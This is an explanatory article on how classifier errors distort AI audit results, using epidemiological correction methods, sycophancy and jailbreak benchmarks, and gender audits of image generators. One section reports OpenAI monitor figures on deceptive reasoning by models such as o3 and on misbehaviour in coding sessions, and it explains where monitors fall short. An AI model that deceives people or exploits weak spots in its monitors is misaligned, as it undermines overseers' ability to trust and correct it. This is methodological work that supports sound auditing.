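# Auditing AI systems with imperfect classifiers: how labelling errors distort conclusions and how they are corrected

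## What it means to measure an AI system with a classifier

An audit of an AI system is a study of how the system behaves, and its main result is usually a rate, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that contain dangerous instructions. To calculate the rate, each reply has to be labelled according to whether the behaviour is present. People can label a few hundred replies, but for tens of thousands auditors mostly use a classifier, which may be a keyword rule, a small trained model or, increasingly, a large language model with written instructions on what to look for. All of these classifiers are called judges. Their mistakes affect the reported rate, and can make a safe system look dangerous or make two systems that behave alike look different. The methods for estimating the error in the rate and correcting some of it come mostly from epidemiology.

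Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran an audit of this kind on 11 language models to measure how readily they side with users who ask for personal advice. The prompts included 3,027 open-ended advice queries and 6,560 statements describing harmful or dubious actions, which produced more than 100,000 replies across the models. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labelled each reply as not endorsing the user's action, endorsing it explicitly, endorsing it implicitly, or neutral. The main measure is explicit endorsements as a share of explicit endorsements and non-endorsements combined. It averaged 47% for the statements about harmful or dubious actions. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

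The 47% is meant to measure sycophancy, or more exactly the explicit endorsement of what the user did. The reference label is the one the auditor treats as correct when checking the judge. Here, two trained undergraduates supplied reference labels for a sample of 800 replies. The judge's labels come from GPT-4o, and only these are counted in the 47%.

The reference label may not match the property even before any classifier is involved. When the two students used all four labels, they agreed only 49% of the time. They agreed 84.4% of the time on the distinction between explicit endorsement and non-endorsement, so Cheng and colleagues built the main result on that distinction and dropped the rest, which left the median model with 885 of its 3,027 replies to the advice queries. The choice is defensible, but it narrows "sycophancy" to the part that people can label consistently, and no amount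 of checking GPT-4o will settle whether that part is the one that matters. *Position* (2025), a paper that applies social-science measurement theory to generative AI, separates the debate over whether a definition captures the concept from the debate over whether the instrument measures the concept as defined.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the same distinction for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. They distinguish an "oracle", which would correctly decide whether a response is undesirable, from the judge that stands in for it. They also give a deliberately silly definition, in which a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this definition without error, but the audit would still measure nothing of interest.

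The difference between the reference label and the judge's label is measurement error, which an auditor can estimate. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes judges that mistake polished presentation for quality, misdescribe the response or invent flaws in it. The reference label may come from a person, from test results for a coding agent, or from the final state of the database for an agent that handles bookings. Reference labels also have errors, but the basic theory starts by assuming they are correct.

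### The two-by-two table

An audit might cover 1,000 chatbot responses, of which 100 are truly harmful. The classifier flags 80 of the harmful responses and misses the other 20. It also flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives) | 20 (misses, or false negatives) | 100 |
| Not harmful | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
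| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

An auditor who relies on the judge alone sees only the bottom row. Everything above it requires reference labels. The quantities that the theory uses all come from this table:

| Quantity | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | share of responses that are harmful | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Flagged rate | share of responses that the judge flags | 125/1,000 = 12.5% |
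| Sensitivity | share of harmful responses that the judge flags | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | share of harmless responses that the judge passes | 855/900 = 0.95 |
| Precision | share of flagged responses that are harmful | 80/125 = 0.64 |
| Youden index (J) | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.75 |

Epidemiologists call the true rate "prevalence", the flagged rate "apparent prevalence", and precision "positive predictive value". In machine learning, sensitivity is usually called "recall". J is the share of harmful responses the judge flags minus the share of harmless ones it flags. This judge flags 80% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones, so its J is 0.75. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0, and its flagged rate is 100% however many responses are harmful.

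Which label counts as "positive" is a convention, and it confuses people. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat correct answers as positive, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct, and a false positive raises the system's measured score. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), on using automated tests to decide whether to release a product change, also treats passes as positive. Its worked example gives the judge a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

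Real judges can be much worse than that. The judge behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Its sensitivity is therefore 0.836, its specificity 0.621 and its J about 0.46. This was the best balance among the candidates MLCommons tested. The developers had tuned it to miss few hazardous responses, which tends to increase false alarms, and responses to jailbreak prompts are hard for human annotators to label too. On the 1,000 responses in the table, a judge with those error rates would flag about 425. MLCommons accordingly tells readers not to treat the absolute unsafe-response rates as precise, but considers the judge stable enough for grading systems against a fixed reference. That makes sense to the extent that the error is non-differential, meaning that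 its rates are the same for every system compared.

### Why accuracy, F1 and agreement are not enough

Auditors often use a single number, such as accuracy, to show that a judge is reliable. The judge in the example labels 935 of 1,000 responses correctly, an accuracy of 93.5%, but its flagged rate overstates the true rate by a quarter. Accuracy depends on the total number of mistakes, here 45 false positives plus 20 misses. The error in the flagged count is the difference between them, 45 minus 20, because each miss cancels one false positive. With the same accuracy, the flagged rate would be 16.5% if all 65 mistakes were false positives and 3.5% if they were all misses. A judge that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 90% and a flagged rate of zero.

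Two other common statistics avoid that last embarrassment. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 0.71 in the example. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each labeller uses each label. Here it is 0.80, so kappa is (0.935 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or about 0.68. Both statistics give a judge that passes everything no credit. But neither fixes the flagged rate, as two other invented judges on the same 1,000 responses make plain:

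| | Harmful responses flagged (of 100) | Harmless responses flagged (of 900) | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (the running example) | 80 | 45 | 93.5% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 12.5% |
| Judge B | 71 | 29 | 94.2% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 10.0% |
| Judge C | 58 | 5 | 95.3% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 6.3% |

Choosing by accuracy or kappa would select judge C, whose reported rate is the furthest from the true rate. Judge B's reported rate is exactly right even though it mislabels 58 responses, because its 29 misses happen to cancel its 29 false positives.

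Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two chatbots. Jailbreaks succeed against each half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the expected measured success rates are 60% for the first and 46% for the second, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false positives on the first and mostly false negatives on the second. Error is called differential when its rates differ between the groups being compared, as they do here.

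Another weakness of precision as a description of a judge is that it depends partly on the system under audit. If judge A is applied to a safer chatbot, with 10 harmful responses in 1,000, it flags 8 of those and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, and its precision drops from 0.64 to 0.14. With a chatbot that is harmful half the time, its precision rises to 0.94. Between these two chatbots, F1, which is calculated partly from precision, rises from 0.24 to 0.86, and kappa rises from 0.22 to 0.75. The judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.80 and 0.95 throughout. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* states, for diagnostic codes in medical records, that these two numbers do not depend on prevalence and fully describe the misclassification. That holds when the harmful responses in one audit are about as easy to recognise as those in another, which an auditor has to check.

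Recent papers differ on how well kappa handles unbalanced labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), an audit of chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis, prefers kappa to F1 on the grounds that it handles such labels well. Three judges reached kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 against the human consensus, with a range of 0.34 to 1.00 on single criteria. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on violations involving file reading but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes the low scores to rarity, which pushes chance agreement close to 1, so that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply.

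The rarity of violations can shrink kappa towards zero but cannot by itself make it negative. A negative kappa means that the judge flagged a smaller share of the cases humans had marked as violations than of the other cases. When a sample contains very few violations, missing two or three can be enough to produce this result, so the score is poor evidence that the judge is either good or bad.

The composition of the checked sample matters for the same reason. Cheng and colleagues report kappas of 0.70 and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their two annotators. They drew equal numbers of replies from each of GPT-4o's four labels, a mix quite unlike the audit's, so a random sample of replies would have given different kappas. A reader cannot recover sensitivity or specificity from a kappa alone. Their cross-tabulations of the labels are more useful, if the reader accounts for how they chose the sample.

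A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of language-model judges, found that some judges repeated their verdicts almost perfectly (test-retest reliability above 0.95) but were severely biased towards answers in a particular position in the prompt.

### Labels for outcomes and labels for groups

In the examples so far, the judge's label plays the outcome role: it marks the behaviour being counted, as GPT-4o's labels do in the sycophancy audit. A label can also play the attribute role, marking the group an item belongs to so that the auditor can compare how a system treats different groups. Audits of image generators use labels this way because the people in generated images do not exist and so have no recorded gender or race. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes automated audits that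 label generated images at scale with pretrained predictors such as CLIP, a model that matches images to text. An auditor can then check whether people labelled as women appear as managers as often as people labelled as men.

Whether a label is an outcome or an attribute depends on the audit's question. If the auditor requests a hundred pictures of doctors and reports the share that look like men, perceived gender is the outcome, and a labelling error changes the count within the group. If perceived gender were instead the attribute used to group the images, the same error would put an image in the wrong group.

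Attribute labels need a reference label just as outcome labels do. For generated people, that reference has to be based on appearance, so the sensible reference for gender is the gender viewers perceive. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) points out that a generated person has no gender identity for a classifier to get wrong, and that only perceived gender exists in such images.

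A disparity measured with a classifier could be the result of classifier error. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of synthetic faces that uses the classifier FairFace to label race, gender and age, answers this objection partly by pointing to the size of the disparities. The racial mix that the generators produced differed from the reference mix by a total variation distance of 0.23 to 0.81, depending on the model. This distance is the share of faces that would have to change category for the two mixes to match. If the generators had really matched the reference, FairFace would have had to mislabel at least 23% of the faces from one model and 81% from another. An error rate of 81% is very hard to believe, and 23% is less so, though the errors would all have to shift the mix in the same direction.

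### Why the theory comes from epidemiology

Public health officials need to know how common a disease is in a population, but they can rarely give everyone the best available test, so they use a cheaper one and count the positives. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The resulting 5.3% is a flagged rate, like the 12.5% above. The rapid test is the judge, and a laboratory immunoassay provides the reference label. In a separate validation study, the rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given negative results to 31 of 32 uninfected people. The same problem arose again on a large scale with COVID-19. *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity* refers to thousands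 of papers that estimated past infection in various populations, all using imperfect tests.

Bross began the statistical work in 1954 by examining how misclassification affects proportions and comparisons between them. Diamond and Lilienfeld (1962), in *Misclassification errors in 2 x 2 tables with one margin fixed*, and Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, extended the analysis of comparisons. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published the prevalence estimator now named after them. Lee and colleagues cite Bross as well as Rogan and Gladen, and apply the same quantities to language-model judges, with a human label in place of the laboratory test.

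## How labelling errors change a single measured rate

The 125 responses that the judge flags in the running example are 80% of the 100 harmful ones plus 5% of the 900 harmless ones. The same sum, written for any judge and any true rate, is:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

In the example, this is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.125. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, use the formula for antibody tests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges and notes that it also covers win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the judge prefers one system's answer. The formula gives the average flagged rate, and the rate in any one sample will be somewhat higher or lower.

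Gathering the terms that contain the true rate turns the formula into a straight line:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

For the judge in the running example, the measured rate is 5% + 0.75 × the true rate. This gives 5% when nothing is harmful and 80% when everything is, so all possible true rates map to measured rates between those two figures.

| True rate | Flagged rate | Error (percentage points) |
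|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | +5.0 |
| 1% | 5.75% | +4.75 |
| 10% | 12.5% | +2.5 |
| 20% | 20.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 42.5% | −7.5 |
| 80% | 65.0% | −15.0 |
| 100% | 80.0% | −20.0 |

The judge overstates low rates because there are many harmless responses to flag by mistake, and understates high rates because there are many harmful ones to miss. The errors cancel where the false positives equal the misses in number:

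cancelling rate = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

If a judge misses 20% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the flagged rate equals the true rate only when the true rate is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. In 1,000 responses with 200 harmful ones, the judge misses 40 and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, so it still flags 200. At any other true rate, the flagged rate lies between the true rate and 20%. The error is 1 − J times the distance from the true rate to 20%, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For this judge, 1 − J is a quarter.

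The cancelling rate depends on the ratio of the two error rates, not their size. A much better judge, with 1% false positives and 4% misses, also has a cancelling rate of 20%, but it distorts other rates less. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers is three times its rate of rejecting right ones, so the cancelling rate is 75%. The error rates that MLCommons published for its jailbreak judge imply a cancelling rate of about 70%, so that judge would overstate how often a system gives hazardous responses if the true rate is lower than that.

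Labelling more responses does not correct for labelling errors, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the flagged rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) measured how often confidence intervals built from uncorrected judge labels contained the true win rate. The intervals nearly always contained it when GPT-5.2 judged Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the judge's errors happened to cancel at that win rate, but they never did when GPT-4o-mini judged the same system.

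### Gender balance in generated images

Audits of image generators are a good place to see the line at work, because the rates are mostly far from zero and the classifiers are accurate. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested the common assumption that a classifier with 97% accuracy gives a gender balance that is about right. They paid online workers to label roughly 9,000 faces from each of two generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text prompts. Then they ran automatic classifiers on the same images and compared the shares. (Whether perceived gender is a valid thing to measure is a separate matter.)

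Hand labelling classed 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces as female. The best classifier correctly labelled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, which gave an estimated female share of about 61%. A weaker one correctly labelled 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men. Its estimate was 53%, which made a generator that produced nearly two women for every man look almost balanced.

For Stable Diffusion, the error was in the opposite direction. Teo and colleagues used CLIP to classify its images, and it correctly labelled 99.8% of women but 97.5% of men. When the prompt asked for the face of "an individual", 18.6% of the images showed women, but CLIP labelled 20.3% as women.

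The cancelling rate explains both directions of error. If "female" is the positive label, the best StyleGAN2 classifier has a cancelling rate of about 24%, and 64.2% is well above it. CLIP's is about 93%, and 18.6% is well below it. The direction of the error depends on the gender mix in the images as well as on the classifier, so neither classifier has a fixed bias for or against women.

Teo and Cheung had earlier called this a "pinching effect" in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2021). As a classifier gets worse, a generator that produces only one gender looks less extreme than it is, and one that produces an even mix can look biased. The even generator looks biased only when the classifier's two error rates differ. If they are equal, the cancelling rate is 50%, so an even mix is measured correctly. With the weaker StyleGAN2 classifier, an even mix would be measured as about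 44% female.

Teo and colleagues propose a correction, CLEAM, that measures the classifier's two accuracies on labelled images and solves the formula for the true share. With the best classifier for StyleGAN2, it estimated the share at 63.8%, which cut the relative error from 4.98% to 0.62%. Across the four classifiers they used to measure that generator's gender balance, the average relative error fell from 8.68% to 0.90%. They measured the accuracies on real photographs and found them close enough to those on generated faces, but another audit would need to check this.

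They also argue that these errors cast doubt on earlier claims of progress, such as a 2.35% relative improvement in fairness that another team measured with the same type of classifier. That goes a little too far. The errors do put the absolute balance in doubt, but a classifier that makes the same errors on the old and new generators misstates both shares without creating a difference between them.

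Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison of seven tools in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* They gave 100 gender-neutral prompts to three text-to-image models and generated 20 images per prompt from each, 6,000 in all. Two annotators labelled every image. About 64% showed men and 24% showed women. In the other 12%, the annotators could not tell the gender because the image had no face, several people or nobody.

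The bias score in this comparison is the gap between the numbers of men and women for a prompt, divided by their total and averaged over the prompts, so 0 is perfectly even and 1 means one gender only for every prompt. Some of the results:

| | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 |
| CLIP | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.600 |
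| CLIP-Prob | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.801 |
| MiVOLO | 0.759 | 0.716 | 0.613 |
| FairFace | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.596 |

CLIP-Prob is a version of CLIP that discards images when it is unsure. Of the seven classifiers, it was the most accurate on the images it kept, at 98.2%, but it gave the least accurate bias scores. It overstated the bias of Dreamlike, the least biased model, by 27% and moved it up to second place. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the discarding, because CLIP-Prob kept only 19% of the images in which people could see the gender clearly. The small number of images left may explain part of the overstatement. Keeping 19% leaves three or four images per prompt, and a sample that small is usually uneven even when it comes from an even mix. For an even mix, the expected bias score is about 0.18 with 20 images and 0.38 with four.

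MiVOLO, a tool for estimating age and gender, came closest of the seven to the hand-labelled overall score for Stable Diffusion XL, although it recognised only 81% of women. Its errors on individual prompts were roughly 1.5 to 2 times as large as FairFace's, so much of its accuracy on the overall score came from errors that cancelled out. Lyu and colleagues then built their own tool, which uses a face detector to discard unusable images before CLIP labels the rest. Its score was within 1.3% of the hand-labelled score for all three models, but they designed it after studying the mistakes on these same 6,000 images, so it may do less well on new ones.

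### Rare behaviours

An error of a few percentage points is tolerable when the true share is 64%. But many safety audits look for behaviour that occurs in at most one response in a thousand, and false positives can then account for nearly all of the measured rate.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 responses are harmful, a true rate of 0.1%. The judge in the running example flags 80 of them, along with 5% of the 99,900 harmless responses, which is 4,995. The flagged rate is 5.08%, about fifty times the true rate, and only 1.6% of the flagged responses are harmful. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.05%, the flagged rate falls only to 5.04%. The false positive rate acts as a floor under the measured rate, so when harmful responses are rare, even large proportional changes in their true rate barely move the measured rate.

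To have an 80% chance of detecting the halving at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 5.4 million responses from each version of the chatbot, compared with about 47,000 with a perfect judge. Even then, the judge's false positive rate would have to be the same for both versions. A rise from 5% to 5.04%, perhaps because the new version writes in a slightly different style, would hide the whole improvement.

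When harmful responses are rare, the judge's specificity affects the flagged rate much more than its sensitivity does. At a true rate of 0.1%, raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% would leave the flagged rate at 5.1%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99.9% instead would lower the flagged rate to 0.18%. That is still nearly twice the true rate, but it would change visibly when the true rate changed.

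Establishing a specificity that high takes a lot of labelled data. If a judge makes no false positives on 3,000 harmless responses, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 0.1%. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) makes the corresponding point about disease surveys, where uncertainty about the test's error rates, above all its specificity, keeps the estimate of prevalence uncertain however many people a survey tests.

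The same paper suggests retesting everyone who tests positive. In an AI audit, the second label has to come from a different source, because the same judge would probably repeat its mistakes. If people read all 5,075 flagged responses in the example and removed the false positives, 80 would remain. The measured rate would then be 0.08%, which is too low only because the judge missed 20 responses that it should have flagged.

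### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A well-known dispute over a false positive floor concerns a COVID-19 antibody survey. In early April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After weighting the sample to resemble the county's population, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had already been infected. According to Gelman and Carpenter, who reanalysed the data, that range implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the county had confirmed. It also implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, well below the 0.5% to 1% that other researchers had estimated from places with outbreaks.

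The argument depended on the test's false positive rate, which the team had estimated from 401 samples from people known not to have had the virus. Two of these had tested positive, a rate of 0.5%, which would produce about 17 of the 50 positives. But two positives are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, gives confidence intervals for it that run up to 1.8% or 1.9%, depending on the method. A rate of 1.5% would produce 50 false positives among 3,330 people even if none of them had ever had the virus.

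Gelman and Carpenter's reanalysis allowed for the uncertainty in both error rates and gave a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8% for the share infected. Toulis used a different method and found a range of 0% to 2%, which would narrow to between 0.7% and 1.5% if the false positive rate was near 0.5%. Toulis also analysed a survey from New York State, where infection was much more common, and estimated fairly confidently that 13% to 17% were infected. An uncertainty of one percentage point in the false positive rate is small relative to an estimate of 15%.

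Bendavid's team responded by collecting more evidence on the test. Their published version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), combines 14 assessments of specificity into an estimate of 99.5% (99.2% to 99.7%). Given these figures, the estimated share infected was 1.2% before weighting (0.7% to 1.8%) and 2.8% after it (1.3% to 4.2%), so an infection rate of zero was no longer plausible.

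Gelman and Carpenter had already objected to this kind of pooling in an earlier revision. The test's specificity seemed to vary from one assessment to another, and a pooled interval treats it as constant. When they allowed it to vary, their preferred interval was 0.1% to 2.1%. The 50 positives and 401 known negatives could not establish the survey's conclusion that infections far exceeded confirmed cases. That conclusion may well have been right, since even 0.7% of the county would have been many times the official count. An auditor who checks a judge on a few hundred harmless responses and then reports a flagged rate of 1% or 2% has the same problem.

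### Working back from a laboratory's flagged rate

AI companies sometimes publish enough about a monitor to attempt the calculation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that checked two models' written reasoning for deception, such as falsely claiming to have done something. In a large set of conversations representative of real use, it flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model, o3, and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall, or sensitivity, at 84%.

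With precision and sensitivity in hand, the conversion looks easy. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision removes the false positives, and dividing by sensitivity puts back the misses:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / sensitivity

In the running example, the correction gives 12.5% × 0.64/0.80 = 10%, which is the true rate. For OpenAI's models, it gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. These are close to the flagged rates because the false positives and the misses nearly cancel.

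The trouble is that precision depends on how common deception is, and OpenAI does not give the share of deceptive conversations in its dataset. If sensitivity and specificity are what carry over from the dataset to real use, that share determines the false positive rate, and the answer changes a good deal:

| Deceptive share of the dataset (assumed) | Implied false positive rate | True rate, o3 | True rate, gpt-5-thinking |
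|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.2% | impossible (below zero) |
| 50% | 19.7% | impossible | impossible |

If the behaviour appeared in more than about 9.6% of the dataset, the monitor's false positives alone would exceed the 2.1% that it flagged for gpt-5-thinking. A share well above 10% would not be surprising, because developers usually fill such datasets with many examples of the behaviour they want to detect. In that case, the monitor must have a lower false positive rate on ordinary conversations than on the dataset. This is quite possible, since everyday exchanges may be easier to clear than conversations chosen as a test. But the published precision and recall would then not determine the true rate in real use. Hand labels for a few hundred of the flagged real conversations would have given the monitor's precision there.

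The drop in deception from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is more certain than either model's rate. If the monitor makes the same errors on both models, the deception rate falls by at least as large a factor as the flagged rate in every row that gives an answer for both.

The published figures leave more uncertainty about rarer behaviour. In the system card for the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports a test in which the model and its predecessor continued coding sessions taken from the company's internal use. A monitor graded the misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and both models reached grade 3 in 0.01% of cases. In a check on 21 real transcripts, each graded ten times, the monitor recognised 97.6% of grade 3 cases. OpenAI gives no false positive rate in its discussion of the monitor's performance.

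A flagged rate of 0.01% means that the monitor cannot have wrongly assigned grade 3 to many more than one case in 10,000 on this traffic. It doesn't show how many of the flagged cases were real. The true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to slightly above 0.01%. The upper end would be higher if real cases resemble the 63 transcripts that OpenAI labelled as borderline, because the monitor graded only 69% of those as 3 or higher. OpenAI wanted to check that severe misbehaviour is rare, and an upper limit is most of what matters for that. The figures would be much less useful for deciding whether the next model misbehaves twice as often.

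### One flag among many samples

People who test a model's safeguards often try the same harmful request many times and count it as a success for the attacker if the judge flags any response. This is a sensible way to represent a persistent attacker, who needs to succeed only once, but it also gives the judge many chances to make a false positive.

If the judge's false positive rate is 5% and its errors are independent, it has about a 92% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses. The chance that it passes all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

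| Harmless responses per request | At least one false flag, 5% false positive rate | At least one false flag, 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

If a judge wrongly flags 5% of refusals as compliance and its errors are independent, a model that refused all 50 attempts at each of 100 requests would appear to have complied at least once on about 92 of them. To hold that figure to 5, the judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% on single responses. In practice, the errors on one request are unlikely to be independent, since the same topic or wording may mislead the judge repeatedly. If the judge flagged either every response to a request or none of them, the share of requests wrongly counted as compliance would stay at 5% however many attempts there were, and real judges fall between this case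 and full independence.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how much such errors matter in practice. The researchers took 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and tried five attack methods on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One method made up to 10,000 attempts per request. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, screened the responses, and people rated 6,642 of those it flagged from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The ratings were based on whether the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. The researchers counted ratings of 3 and above as harmful.

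By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses were harmful and 5,205 were not, so StrongREJECT's precision was about 22%. The percentages printed beside those counts are the other way round, with 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are more likely to be right, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the harm score rises.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of them harmful. They reported an average accuracy of 57% in one passage and 53% in another, while guessing would give 50%. On a sample split evenly like this one, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so 57% corresponds to a J of 0.14. With such a judge, a rise in the true rate from 10% to 60% would raise the flagged rate by only 7 points. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a response harmful did not solve the problem. For one judge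 and one model, the chance that a random harmful response scored above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

The paper's conclusion that judges in this kind of testing do little better than a coin flip is too broad. The sample included only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so it excluded most of the plain refusals, which are easy to label. The four judges would surely have done better on the full set of responses. The sample also contains none of the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so it cannot be used to estimate StrongREJECT's sensitivity. The finding about precision is better supported, because under an any-flag rule the result depends only on the flagged responses.

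To estimate the effect on published results, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack's outputs. On their main example model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the adjustment. This reversal is good evidence that false positives differ between attacks, but the adjusted rates are rough because multiplying by precision removes false positives without adding back the cases the judge missed. In the running example, it would turn the measured 12.5% into 8%, below the true 10%.

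The paper also recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before declaring a success. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being right, five flags would include at least one truly harmful response 71% of the time. But flags on the same request probably tend to be right or wrong together. A model that never complies will also collect false flags if there are enough attempts. With a 5% false positive rate, 50 harmless responses produce 2.5 false flags on average and at least two 72% of the time, so an auditor can conclude little from the number of flags without knowing the number of attempts.

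## Errors that are the same in every group compared

In many audits, the auditor wants to know which of two chatbots is more harmful, or whether a new version is safer than the old one, and cares less about either system's rate of harm on its own. If the same judge labels both systems and makes mistakes at the same rates on both, some of the mistakes cancel out in the comparison, but the gap between the flagged rates is still smaller than the real gap by a fixed factor.

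*Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) formally defines error as non-differential when, for each true status, the probability of a correct measurement is the same in every group.

### The observed gap is J times the real gap

The proof takes two lines. For systems A and B, the formula for the flagged rate gives:

flagged rate of A = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate of A

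flagged rate of B = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate of B

The false positive floor, 1 − specificity, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other:

difference in flagged rates = J × difference in true rates

J is never more than 1, so the expected gap cannot be larger than the real one, and it has the right sign as long as J is positive. If J is zero, the expected gap is zero whatever the real gap is. If J is negative, meaning that the judge flags harmless responses more often than harmful ones, the expected gap has the wrong sign. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) applies this result to successive versions of AI agents and traces it to Bross's 1954 paper on misclassification. Epidemiologists call the shrinkage of the gap "attenuation" or "bias towards the null", where the null is no difference.

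Suppose that 10% of system A's responses and 20% of system B's are harmful, and that the judge from the running example labels the responses of both.

| | True | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 12.5% |
| System B | 20% | 20% |
| Difference | 10 points | 7.5 points |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 1.75 |

System B's flagged rate is correct because this judge's false positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate is 20%. The whole loss therefore comes from overstating System A's rate.

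Ratios do not shrink by a fixed factor. The floor adds the same 5 points to both flagged rates, which shrinks the ratio more when the true rates are low. At true rates of 1% and 2%, the flagged rates are 5.75% and 6.5%, so a ratio of 2 shrinks to 1.13. The difference still shrinks by exactly a quarter, from 1 point to 0.75.

The ratio between groups is unchanged in one case, when specificity is perfect. Each flagged rate is then sensitivity times the true rate, so sensitivity cancels out of the ratio. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and no false positives, true rates of 10% and 20% become 8% and 16%, which is still a ratio of 2, although the difference has shrunk from 10 points to 8. For tests that turn a continuous score into a yes or no, Martin's *Example of Misclassification Bias* recommends a cutoff with very high specificity. This is good advice for an auditor who will report a ratio, but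 it may be the wrong choice for one who will report a difference. With the same true rates, a judge that catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would report 14.5% and 24%, which preserves 9.5 of the 10 points but cuts the ratio to 1.66.

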